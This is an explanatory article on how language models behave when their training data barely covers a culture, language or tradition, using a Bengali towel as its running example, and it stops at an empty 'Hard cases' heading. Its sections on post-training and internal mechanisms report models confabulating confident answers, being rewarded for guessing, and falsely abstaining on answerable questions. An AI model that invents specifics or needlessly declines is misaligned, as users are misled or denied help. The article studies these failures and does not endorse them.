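# What language models do when their training data says little about a culture, language or moral tradition

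## How a training corpus can be silent

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. Hardly anyone has written about many languages, local customs and moral traditions, or the writing about them never reached the internet. When people ask a model about one of these, it may make something up, draw on a better-documented culture, or say that it does not know.

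Weavers in Jugihati, in Gopalganj, Bangladesh, make a gamcha (a handmade towel) called Buti gamcha. Hasan, Naswan and colleagues (2026), in *When English Rewrites Local Knowledge*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 what it is called. The English reply was "Jugihat Gamcha", which is just the place name followed by the word for towel. The Bangla (Bengali) reply gave the same label and a longer one with Gopalganj in front, and added that people usually call the towel this. Neither reply would seem odd to someone who had never been to Gopalganj.

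### What a model learns from

The training corpus is the text a language model learns from. Developers take most of it from the web, very often through Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation that copies billions of pages and gives the copies away. They add books, encyclopedias, scientific papers and code, and use software to remove duplicates and pages that look like junk.

Pretraining comes first and uses nearly all of this text. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it gave the actual next token probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is near 0. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the penalty.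 It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Afterwards, the model keeps only the accumulated effect of these adjustments, with no stored copy of the pages. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out that the average adjustment from a fact is proportional to the fact's frequency in the corpus. A name that appears only twice therefore has very little effect on the parameters.

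A pretrained model only continues text. Given a question, it may well add four more, as an exam paper would. Post-training makes it answer users. Developers train it on sample questions with good answers, then have it write its own answers, which people or other programs score, and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because post-training usually uses a tiny amount of text compared with pretraining, it has a large effect on how the model answers, including whether it ever answers "I don't know", but rather little on whether its parameters contain the name of a towel from Gopalganj.

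### Kinds of silence

A corpus is silent on a question when it contains none, or almost none, of the information needed to answer it correctly. This can happen even when the corpus has plenty of text on the subject.

Songs, genealogies and rules of conduct can pass by word of mouth for centuries without being written down. Researchers have trouble even testing models on this knowledge, because they need a written answer to mark against. In one collection of 717 Bengali questions, 12.4% draw on oral tradition, but someone had to transcribe the material first.

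Other knowledge exists only on paper that nobody has scanned, or on websites that no crawler has visited. Local books supplied 32.4% of the same Bengali collection, more than any other source, and Hasan and colleagues went through eight of them by hand. Common Crawl now asks speakers of languages other than English to submit addresses of sites they know. Thom Vaughan, an engineer at the foundation, reported in 2025 that 67 people had supplied over 4,700 new addresses, a small start compared with the billions of pages in a crawl.

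Far more often, a subject appears in the corpus, but only a few times. Mentions follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few names appear very often and most almost never. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) shows this pattern for countries in the corpus of OLMo 2, a family of models with openly published training data. Mentions of villages are probably at least as uneven. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) drew an entire test group from names that occur exactly once in the OLMo 2 corpus.

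Some peoples have been described only by outsiders. The Sentinelese of the Andaman Islands, for example, refuse contact with the rest of the world. From outsiders' accounts, a model can learn a good deal about Indian policy towards the island, but not what the Sentinelese call themselves.

A corpus can also contain information in one language but not in the language of the question. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, notes that the Philippine internet is largely in English. A fact about Manila may therefore appear a thousand times in English and never in Tagalog, and a model asked about it in Tagalog may or may not produce it.

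A corpus can include one account of events but contain much more text supporting a rival account. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, a large public collection of web text for pretraining, compared with 8.3% for Turkmen, 6.8% for Khmer and 0.2% for Chinese. The collection may also include what Uyghur families say about their own recent history, but a model learns from the balance of the text, and a state-funded publisher can produce more text than a great many families. The percentages do not show which account prevails on any one event, and they may partly reflect which sites the crawler reached.

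Finally, a corpus can be silent because people deliberately withhold what they know. Many Aboriginal Australian communities keep certain ceremonies and stories for initiated members and do not want them in print, let alone in a model. Website owners can also use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away, and Common Crawl undertakes to respect it. The Common Crawl Foundation holds that what people write in a language ultimately belongs to the community that speaks it. If we accept that, this silence is not a defect, and a model should say that it cannot answer.

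One subject can fit several of these descriptions at once. The distinctions matter mainly because the remedies differ. More crawling will find the website that the crawler missed, but it won't capture the song that nobody recorded, and for Uyghur it may only add more state news.

### Web text and speakers

For whole languages, the imbalance is easy to measure. Common Crawl runs a language detector over its pages and publishes the results. Burkert and colleagues compared each language's share of a March 2026 crawl with the number of people who speak it as a first or later language.

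| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl pages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 |
| Dzongkha | 0.17 | 0.0001 |

Tamil and Basque have the same share of pages, although Tamil has more than a hundred times as many speakers. Per speaker, Icelandic has roughly 800 times as many pages as Tagalog. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) describes the divide as one of income, with the web covering the languages of wealthy countries extensively and those of poorer countries thinly, even where hundreds of millions of people speak them. Bengali, for example, has about 285 million speakers but less than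 0.5% of web content, according to Roy and Roy's *Structural Silence* (2026). They also calculate that there are 67 English tokens for every Bengali one, but they divide the size of one collection by that of a different one, so the ratio is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

Published figures for English on the web differ. W3Techs (2026), which surveys the technology of websites, found English on 49.7% of the sites whose language it could identify at the end of June. Common Crawl's July crawl had English on 40.6% of pages. As *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) explains, one survey counts sites and the other counts pages, and neither counts tokens, which are what a model trains on. English has an even larger share of the datasets that developers share with each other. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) examined Hugging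 Face, the main site for sharing them, and found that English makes up 57% of the text by volume, compared with 42% of Common Crawl pages and 18% of the world's speakers.

For the languages with the least text, amounts are more informative than percentages. *AfrIFact* (2026) lists how much text several African languages have in MADLAD, a cleaned collection of web pages. Hausa, with 77 million speakers, has 630 megabytes, and Yoruba, with 46 million, has 239 megabytes. Wolof, with 5 million speakers, has 5 megabytes, about the length of one Bible. News coverage is even patchier. *Infini-News* (2026) found that Common Crawl's news archive has no publisher for some small languages in some months.

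Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text to train on, however many people speak it, but they use different cutoffs. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) sets the cutoff at 0.1% of Common Crawl. This makes Tamil, Urdu, Telugu and Swahili low-resource and leaves Bengali just above the cutoff, though the paper groups Bengali with the low-resource languages for a second set of test questions. Burkert and colleagues put Tamil in their middle tier. The Common Crawl shares are also incomplete, because they come from a detector that recognises only 160 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages and probably undercounts those with non-Latin scripts.

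### Counting mentions

A language's share of the web is a poor guide to how often a corpus mentions a particular object, such as a towel. Measuring that requires searching the corpus, most simply by counting exact matches for the object's name. Ye and colleagues did this for every name in their test, across the whole pretraining corpus of OLMo 2.

Searching for an exact string misses some relevant mentions and returns some irrelevant ones. A search for "Buffalo Bills", an American football team, misses "the Bills" and "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" brings in the city. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled each mention in English Wikipedia with the entity it refers to and searched by label. Their method beat string search on 66% to 80% of the entities they tried. More than 97% of what it returned was relevant, while for string search that figure fell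 as low as 27%. String search surely works worse for Bengali village names than for football teams. The researchers' own English translation of the towel question has "Jugihat" where the Bangla has "Jugihati", and a search in Latin letters will not find the name in Bangla script.

A stricter method counts the documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, these are documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found that the extra condition was necessary, because when fewer than five documents contained the pair, the count for the subject alone, or for the answer alone, no longer predicted whether a model would be right. A corpus may therefore contain many pages about Gopalganj and still not help a model answer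 the question about the towel. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) applies the idea to culture. It looks for documents that link a culture to one of its symbols, and favours those that hardly mention other cultures.

None of these methods can count oral knowledge, and none works on a corpus that its owner keeps closed, as GPT-5.4's is. We can therefore only infer from GPT-5.4's answers that its corpus is silent on Buti gamcha, and the inference is weak because a model can also fail on things its corpus contains. Researchers often use a public corpus as a stand-in. Kandpal and colleagues found some support for this. When they ranked quiz questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five English collections, the rankings agreed closely, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. It is not known whether this agreement extends to Bengali crafts.

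### Document counts and accuracy

The study by Kandpal and colleagues is now old, but most later work on rare facts starts from it. They counted the documents that mentioned both a question and its answer in English collections of up to 825 gigabytes, then compared the counts with the accuracy of models trained on those collections. The largest model, BLOOM, has 176 billion parameters. On TriviaQA quiz questions, it got about 25% right when ten documents mentioned both question and answer, and more than 55% when ten thousand did.

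Human performance suggests that questions about rare things are not inherently harder. On a second question set, people who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters on C4, an English web collection. They then deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, 100 from each frequency band, and trained a second model on what remained, about 70% of the collection. The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Accuracy barely changed on questions that had had few, because the first model could not answer those either.

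This is good evidence that the documents cause the accuracy, at least for well-covered facts. For barely covered facts, the experiment had almost no documents to remove. The document counts were also rough. The researchers read a sample of 300 supposedly relevant documents and found that a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful. They also discarded every question with a count of zero, reasonably assuming a software error, so the study has no data on facts that the corpus doesn't cover at all.

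Its most quoted result is a forecast. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the line and concluded that a model would need over 10<sup>18</sup> parameters, more than five million times BLOOM's size, to match people or a strong specialised system of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 10<sup>15</sup>, which is hardly more encouraging.)

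The forecast held everything except size fixed, but developers have changed much else. Gottesman and colleagues give scores for three open models of about the same size on PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure things. Pythia, the oldest, got 8.7%, OLMo got 10.4% and OLMo 2 got 13.9%. Better data and training evidently raise accuracy even when size stays about the same. Still, where subject and answer often occur together, the same three models scored 67%, 66% and 74%, so the gap between common and rare facts has hardly shrunk. Burkert and colleagues found that low-resource languages have been catching up in translation quality as new models are released, though quality still closely follows a language's share of Common Crawl (a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of the share). Models that can look up documents before they answer also depend less on what the corpus contains.

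Ye and colleagues provide the most direct recent measurement, because they could check what was in their models' training data. The largest OLMo 2 model, with 32 billion parameters, correctly answered 80% to 83% of multiple-choice questions on material from its corpus, compared with 70% to 76% for the 7-billion version. On events later than the corpus, the larger model scored 44% and the smaller one 33% to 34%. These later scores are low partly because the researchers had removed every question that any of their models could answer without seeing the options. Some of the 44% must also come from lucky or educated guesses among the options, which a model doesn't have when it answers an open-ended question.

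## Why a model answers when it has no information

When asked what people in Jugihati call their towel, GPT-5.4 gave a name instead of saying that it did not know. Researchers attribute answers like this to three causes. Pretraining leads a model to generate plausible statements that are absent from its training data, at a rate that depends on how many facts the data mentions only once. Post-training often rewards a guess more than an admission of ignorance. Inside the model, the computations that favour answering tend to outweigh those that favour declining.

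Most of this research is about "hallucination", which usually means any plausible falsehood. That includes both confabulation, where a model makes up specifics without any information to base them on, and substitution, where it gives an answer that belongs to a better-documented culture. An explanation of one may not explain the other. The evidence comes mainly from birthdays, quiz questions and synthetic biographies, so applying it to crafts, customs and moral traditions is partly conjecture.

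### Facts that appear only once

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements about which village makes which craft. Famous crafts appear in dozens of statements each, but 200 crafts appear in only one. We can estimate the chance that the next such statement anyone writes will be about a craft missing from the corpus by removing a statement at random and checking whether the other 999 mention its craft. They will not if it was one of the 200, so the estimate is 20%.

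Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. The estimate, which is the share of the sample that occurs exactly once, comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) applied it to language models. A model that predicts text well has to allow for the 20% of statements that will be new, so it spreads about a fifth of its probability over statements of the right form that are absent from the corpus. Far more of these are false than true, since any of thousands of villages might make a given craft, and nothing in the corpus shows which are true. Because the model generates text from the same probabilities, about a fifth of what it writes about village crafts will be new, and nearly all of that will be false, even if the corpus contains no errors.

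This first version of the argument left out questions and had no place for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, added both. They call a question a singleton if the training data contain it exactly once with an answer. The singleton rate, *sr*, is the number of singletons divided by *N*, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

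error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions allows, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is.

Their example is birthdays, where each person has 364 possible wrong dates. If a fifth of 100 million training examples are singletons, then 2/*E* is 0.005 and the term with *N* is 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model will be wrong at least 18% of the time. The theorem also shows that some calibrated model can keep its errors to about 20%, so the singleton rate is close to the best that a calibrated model can do. With only a million examples, however, the term with *N* grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum error rate drops below 8%.

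These rates are averages over all birthday questions, including those about famous people. If the corpus never mentions someone's birthday, a guess will be right about once in 365 tries.

Calibration means that a model's probabilities match actual frequencies, as when it rains on 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. The theorem requires only a weak form of calibration, measured by *δ*, the difference between the total probability the model gives to all answers it rates above 1/*E* and the share of the training distribution that those answers make up. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero because, if the two totals differed, multiplying the model's probabilities for those answers by a constant would reduce its average penalty. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but noticeably less so after reinforcement learning, a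 form of post-training that adjusts a model according to the scores its answers receive.

A model can escape the bound by being badly calibrated. One that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it is useless for predicting text, because people seldom write "I don't know" where a birthday belongs. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, models that have had no training beyond pretraining. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, lists the belief that hallucination is inevitable in general as a misconception. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the corpus would not be enough, though, because the theorem already allows for a corpus with many of them. This first step explains why a model tends to make things up after pretraining, but not why the tendency survives post-training.

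Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether models make more false statements when more of their training facts appear only once. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on film facts such as actor, director and year. As the share of once-seen facts (the singleton rate) went from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. That is half the rise the singleton rate alone would suggest, which the bound permits because calibration also got worse. Versions of T5 and GPT-2 showed the same tendency after fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples, in this case synthetic biographies. These models are very small by current standards, and the exact numbers varied so much between models that Miao and Kearns advise against reading precise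 coefficients into the bound.

The bound also assumes that facts are arbitrary, with each correct answer drawn at random and independently of the rest. Birthdays fit this well. Country capitals are just as arbitrary, but they appear so often that the singleton rate is zero. The bound then sets no minimum error rate, and models do rarely get capitals wrong. Titles of books and articles also usually appear several times, on authors' own pages and in catalogues, but models became notorious for inventing them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one reason, so a model may still make up an answer about something its corpus mentions repeatedly.

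The singleton rate is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Nobody has published one for the customs or crafts of a thinly documented culture in a commercial model's corpus, and nobody outside the company could calculate it. The rate is probably high, because mentions are so unevenly distributed. But craft names are less arbitrary than birthdays. Many crafts are named after a place, so "Jugihat Gamcha" was a reasonable guess.

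### What fine-tuning rewards

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it lacks the facts. Whether it does depends partly on the fine-tuning examples whose questions the model cannot answer from its parameters. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) explains what a model learns from these examples.

Imagine a fine-tuning example that asks about an obscure village and supplies the correct answer. If pretraining left no trace of the fact, the model has little to connect the question with the answer. It can still reduce its penalty by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess":

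*P*<sub>unf</sub>(*y*) = arg min<sub>*P*(*y*)</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *L*(*P*(*y*), *s<sub>i</sub>*)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar examples. *P*(*y*) is a set of probabilities for the possible answers *y*, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the correct answer (or the scoring rule) for example *i*, and *L* is the penalty. *P*(*y*) does not depend on the question, so the formula gives the single set of probabilities with the lowest total penalty across all the unfamiliar examples. Under the usual penalty, −log *p*, these probabilities are the frequencies of the answers. If half of the unfamiliar examples have the answer B and half have C, the best guess gives each of those letters a probability of ½, for an average penalty of 0.69. Spreading the probability evenly over A, B, C and D would raise the average penalty to 1.39.

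Kang and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model Meta released in 2023. They used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the right answer a low probability. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on examples whose correct answers were spread evenly across A, B, C and D, and another on examples where the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On familiar test questions, both copies gave the right letter the highest probability. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's probabilities moved towards 25% for each letter, and the second's moved towards 50% each for B and C.

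One experiment used TriviaQA, where the model has to write its own answer, to compare three sets of fine-tuning examples. When every example had its true answer, the model gave more and more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar examples had the answer "I don't know" instead, the model declined more and more often. The third set had the same number of "I don't know" answers, but spread at random over familiar and unfamiliar questions, and the model trained on it declined about equally often whether or not it was likely to be right. A developer who adds refusals without first checking what the model can answer may therefore teach it to decline questions it could have answered (false abstention) as well as those it couldn't.

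Reinforcement learning led to the same pattern through rewards. In one version of the experiment, a correct answer earned +2, a wrong answer −3, and abstaining also −3. A random guess among four options then earns on average

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

which is bad, but better than the −3 for abstaining. In fact, under these rewards guessing wins whenever there is any chance at all of being right. In the other version abstaining earned 0. With a probability *p* of being right, answering now earns 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3, which is above zero only if *p* is more than 60%. On unfamiliar questions the first model increasingly guessed and the second increasingly abstained.

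Most public tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai and colleagues found this kind of grading in nine of the ten influential tests they examined. Developers rely partly on such scores when choosing between versions of a model. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and made many fewer errors.

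A newer version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With each question, the models were told how much credit they would earn for abstaining. They abstained more as the credit rose, but not nearly enough. Where the rules amounted to a penalty of three or nine points for a wrong answer, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering.

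These results fit the idea that training rewards guessing, but they do not test the blind guess, because nobody outside the companies knows which fine-tuning examples were unfamiliar to the models. The direct evidence is for one small model from 2023, though a later model provides some indirect support. Google reported that including examples that encourage refusal made Gemma 2 more factual, as the blind guess would lead us to expect.

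The formula is also too simple for the towel example. GPT-5.4 built its label from the name of the village in the question, which a blind guess would have ignored. Presumably fine-tuning taught the model that a good answer takes the form of a short, confident name, and the model took the rest from the question.

Another experiment by Kang and colleagues, on reward models, may matter more for thinly documented cultures. Developers often train these separate models to score answers during reinforcement learning, and they have gaps in their knowledge too. A reward model whose unfamiliar training examples were all correct answers learned to rate unfamiliar answers as correct, including false ones, while one whose unfamiliar examples were all incorrect learned to reject them. If a company's reward model was trained on few examples about Bengali crafts, and most were good answers, it could reward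 an invented name as readily as a real one. This is conjecture, but a company could easily test it by giving its reward model a list of real and made-up names.

### Familiarity signals inside the model

A model needs an internal signal that distinguishes familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones if it is to decline only when it lacks the facts. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found such a signal in Gemma 2 (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They asked the pretrained model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

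A model represents each token in a sentence as a long list of numbers. The researchers analysed these lists with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Some directions were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The same directions worked for all four types of name. The top unknown-name direction responded to a made-up player, Wilson Brown, and to the misspelled name "Michael Joordan".

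Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these directions in the post-trained version of Gemma 2. When they strengthened the unknown-name direction, the smaller model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names and also declined questions about a famous player. It refused much less often when they edited its parameters to remove this direction. Strengthening the known-name direction had a weaker effect on average, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were smaller in a larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-name direction seems to work partly by weakening the components that carry facts from the name to the place where the answer begins.

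The researchers had found these directions in the pretrained model, so post-training apparently used an existing signal. This fits the TriviaQA result, where Llama 2 learned to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions in particular.

Anthropic has described a similar mechanism in its model Claude. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declined to answer by default, but signals for known names switched off this refusal. Claude declined a question about Michael Batkin, a made-up person, until researchers artificially activated those signals, after which it invented details. The refusal can also be wrongly switched off without any intervention. A review of Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name may be familiar enough to switch it off even if the model lacks the fact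 requested.

Many questions about thinly documented cultures use familiar words to ask about something obscure. Bangladesh is a familiar name and "gamcha" is an ordinary Bengali word, but this particular towel is obscure. The familiar words might well be enough to prevent a refusal. That is a plausible guess about GPT-5.4, but the experiments used names of people, films, cities and songs, so confirming it would require a test on customs and crafts.

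### Answering early, declining late

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied why a model may answer even though its internal state contains evidence that it should not. They looked at the moment just before the model writes its first word. At that point it has given every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, which determines the token's probability. Some tokens typically begin an abstention, such as "I don't know" or "Insufficient evidence". The researchers took the highest score among these, *z<sub>a</sub>*, and the highest score among all other tokens, *z<sub>c</sub>*, and defined the commit-abstain margin for a question *x* as

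Δ(*x*) = *z<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) − *z<sub>a</sub>*(*x*)

A model leans towards abstaining when the margin between its leading answer token and its leading abstention token is negative, and towards answering otherwise. On one unanswerable question, a small Qwen 3.5 model had a margin of +3.25, which made the answer token about 26 times as probable as the abstention token. The sign of the margin matched whether the models answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

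The study tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. It used three existing test sets, each of which includes questions that no model could properly answer. Some of these questions had no definite answer, some came with a passage that did not contain the answer, and some needed a document that the researchers had removed. On average, the margin still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the larger Qwen 3.5 to 41% for the smaller Gemma 3. The margin was still informative, because an answerable question had a higher margin than an unanswerable one about 81% of the time.

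Each component of a model adds to a running total as the computation passes through the layers, so researchers can split the margin into each component's contribution. To find which components mattered, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each one and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the gates toward open, and separately toward closed, and noted which ones resisted. In the median model, these gates belonged to 5.2% of the components, which the researchers call the Commit-Abstain Circuit.

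Roughly the first 80% of the layers pushed towards answering, even on questions that the model eventually declined. The push towards abstaining came mostly in the last layers, and on the wrongly answered questions it was too weak to outweigh the earlier layers. Amplifying the components that favour answering by a factor of ten nearly eliminated false abstention, but the model still answered many unanswerable questions even when the components that favour abstaining were amplified by a factor of a thousand.

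In the same study, removing the early components led to more answering, whereas it should have led to more abstaining if they only pushed for an answer. The removal switched 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. It also made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. Besides pushing for an answer, the early components evidently help to tell these questions apart.

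Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small network to decide whether the model should answer, based on the separate contributions of the circuit's components. The network made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than deciding by the sign of the margin, and cut false abstention from 32.0% to 12.7%. It improved results by an average of 6.9 points on two sets of questions it had not been trained on. A much simpler statistical classifier achieved most of the original gain, 10.6 points. The individual contributions therefore contain useful evidence about whether a question can be answered, and some of it is lost when the model adds them up.

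It is uncertain how far this applies when the training data lacks the answer. In the study, the question or the accompanying passage usually gave some sign that no answer was available. People in Jugihati know the answer to the question about the towel, and nothing in the question's wording shows that the training data lacks it. Nguyen and colleagues expressly exclude wrong answers to answerable questions. A policy like theirs might still work on cultural questions if unfamiliar names produce the same kind of evidence inside the model as a missing passage does, but they did not test that.

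### Why the guess may come from another culture

The three steps explain confabulation well. Rare facts leave a model with many plausible answers and no way to choose between them, the rewards favour answering anyway, and a late signal to abstain may be too weak. Birthdays are the clearest example. When asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn, and told to answer only if it knew, the open model DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

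Substitution needs a further explanation because the wrong answer is not random. The familiarity signals and the Commit-Abstain Circuit relate to whether a model answers at all, but they explain little about whose custom it will describe. The likelier explanation is that customs often violate the assumption that facts are arbitrary.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) analyse the case where unseen facts follow patterns. They separate the unseen statements that the corpus makes plausible, each with a probability of being true between *α* and *β*, from the many more that are almost certainly false. Among the plausible statements that a model generates, the ratio of true to false lies between *α*/(1 − *α*) and *β*/(1 − *β*). If each has an even chance of being true, the model produces one true new statement for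 each false one. In tests on materials science and genomics, models whose training data contained more facts that appeared only once made more correct predictions about results they could not have seen. Models that go beyond their corpus therefore produce both true and false statements, in a proportion that depends largely on how regular the subject is.

Customs are partly predictable, because neighbouring peoples often share dishes, wedding clothes and rules about hospitality. When the training data contains nothing about a people, a model's best guess is whatever holds for similar peoples in the data, and sometimes that guess will be right. But if most of the training text about weddings comes from a few rich countries, the model may give most of the probability to a white dress for a bride whose people have never worn one. That prediction is statistically sensible, but it substitutes another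 people's custom for hers. Uzunoglu and colleagues did not study culture, so this extension of their argument is conjecture.

Fine-tuning could add to the effect. A model that guesses blindly should fall back on the answers that were common among the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. If annotators wrote most of those answers from their own experience of the United States or Europe, the model would tend to describe American and European customs. Efforts to reduce confabulation could also lead models to substitute one culture's customs for another's more often. Miao and Kearns found that repeating 5% of the training examples ten times late in fine-tuning cut false statements by about 40% in a small T5 model, apparently by concentrating probability on facts the model had learned well. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition made the problem worse, and early repetition cut false statements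 by only 8% to 10%. Miao and Kearns warn that repetition may lead a model to bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong. When the question is about an obscure custom, most of the well-learned facts will be about other cultures.

If this is right, a model choosing among arbitrary candidates should keep changing its answer when we repeat a question, as DeepSeek-V3 did, while a model relying on a pattern should give the same answer each time. Kalai and colleagues had models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced wrong answers from 28% to 9% of questions, and right answers from 71% to 61%. This check would probably miss a white wedding dress that appears in both answers. It would also have missed "Jugihat Gamcha", which GPT-5.4 gave in both English and Bangla, so an invented answer can also be consistent when the question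 supplies the material for it.

These steps don't explain cases where a model has the right information and still answers from another culture. To study cases where the information is missing, researchers could easily adapt the experiment by Kang and colleagues with the letters B and C. They could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same unfamiliar questions about customs, one with Japanese answers and the other with Brazilian answers, and then ask both about a people that neither has read about.

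## Telling confabulation, substitution and admitted ignorance apart

When its training data doesn't cover a question, a model can give at least six kinds of response besides the right answer. The towel from Jugihati, whose real name is Buti gamcha, shows how they differ.

| Response | Definition | Possible reply about the towel |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Specific content stated as fact with nothing behind it | "The local name is Jugihat Gamcha." |
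| Substitution | Something true or typical of a better-documented culture, given as this people's own | The name of a famous towel from another district |
| Admission of ignorance | The model says that it does not know, and it could not have answered | "I don't know what people there call it." |
| False abstention | The model says that it does not know, but it could have answered correctly | The same words, from a model that gives the right name when we rephrase the question |
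| False denial | The model says that a real thing does not exist | "Jugihati has no towel of its own." |
| Generic answer | A reply so unspecific that it would fit almost any place | "It is a traditional handwoven towel." |

A marker can tell from an answer key that "Jugihat Gamcha" is wrong, but must also know that no better-known towel has that name before calling it a confabulation rather than a substitution. An admission of ignorance and a false abstention can have the same wording, so the marker has to tell them apart by finding out what else the model can say.

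The usual method is to ask the same question in different ways. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) put quiz questions to two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, in 30 paraphrases and under several instructions and settings. If the model first gave a wrong answer but any other version of the question produced the right one, the information was evidently accessible, and they call the error a semantic illusion. The name refers to the way people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. If no version produced the right answer and the model never expressed doubt, they call the error a confabulation. Semantic illusions made up 62% of the errors and confabulations 36%. Ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as thirty. More paraphrases could only move errors out of the confabulation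 category, so 36% is an upper limit.

Their definition of confabulation is broader than the one in the table. A model that describes a bride in white under all thirty wordings would count as confabulating, even if it took the dress from another culture. Asking again helps to establish whether a model has the information, but not where a wrong answer came from. It also can't expose a lucky guess. If the weavers had happened to name their towel after the village, GPT-5.4 would have answered correctly without knowing the name.

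Generic answers should be scored separately for truth and specificity. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) builds on the philosopher Paul Grice's view that cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation needs but assert only what they have grounds for. Someone unsure where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born can say "Australia", which is less informative than the correct answer, "Victoria", but far better than naming the wrong state. "A place" would also be true, but useless. The larger of the models tested preferred specific completions even when the names were invented and true general completions were available. These were Pythia models from 2023 without any post-training, so current assistants may behave differently. *JuICE* (2026), a test of how well LLM judges spot cultural errors, has a separate category for "hollow" or "generic" replies,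 used only when the missing detail was essential.

### Hard cases

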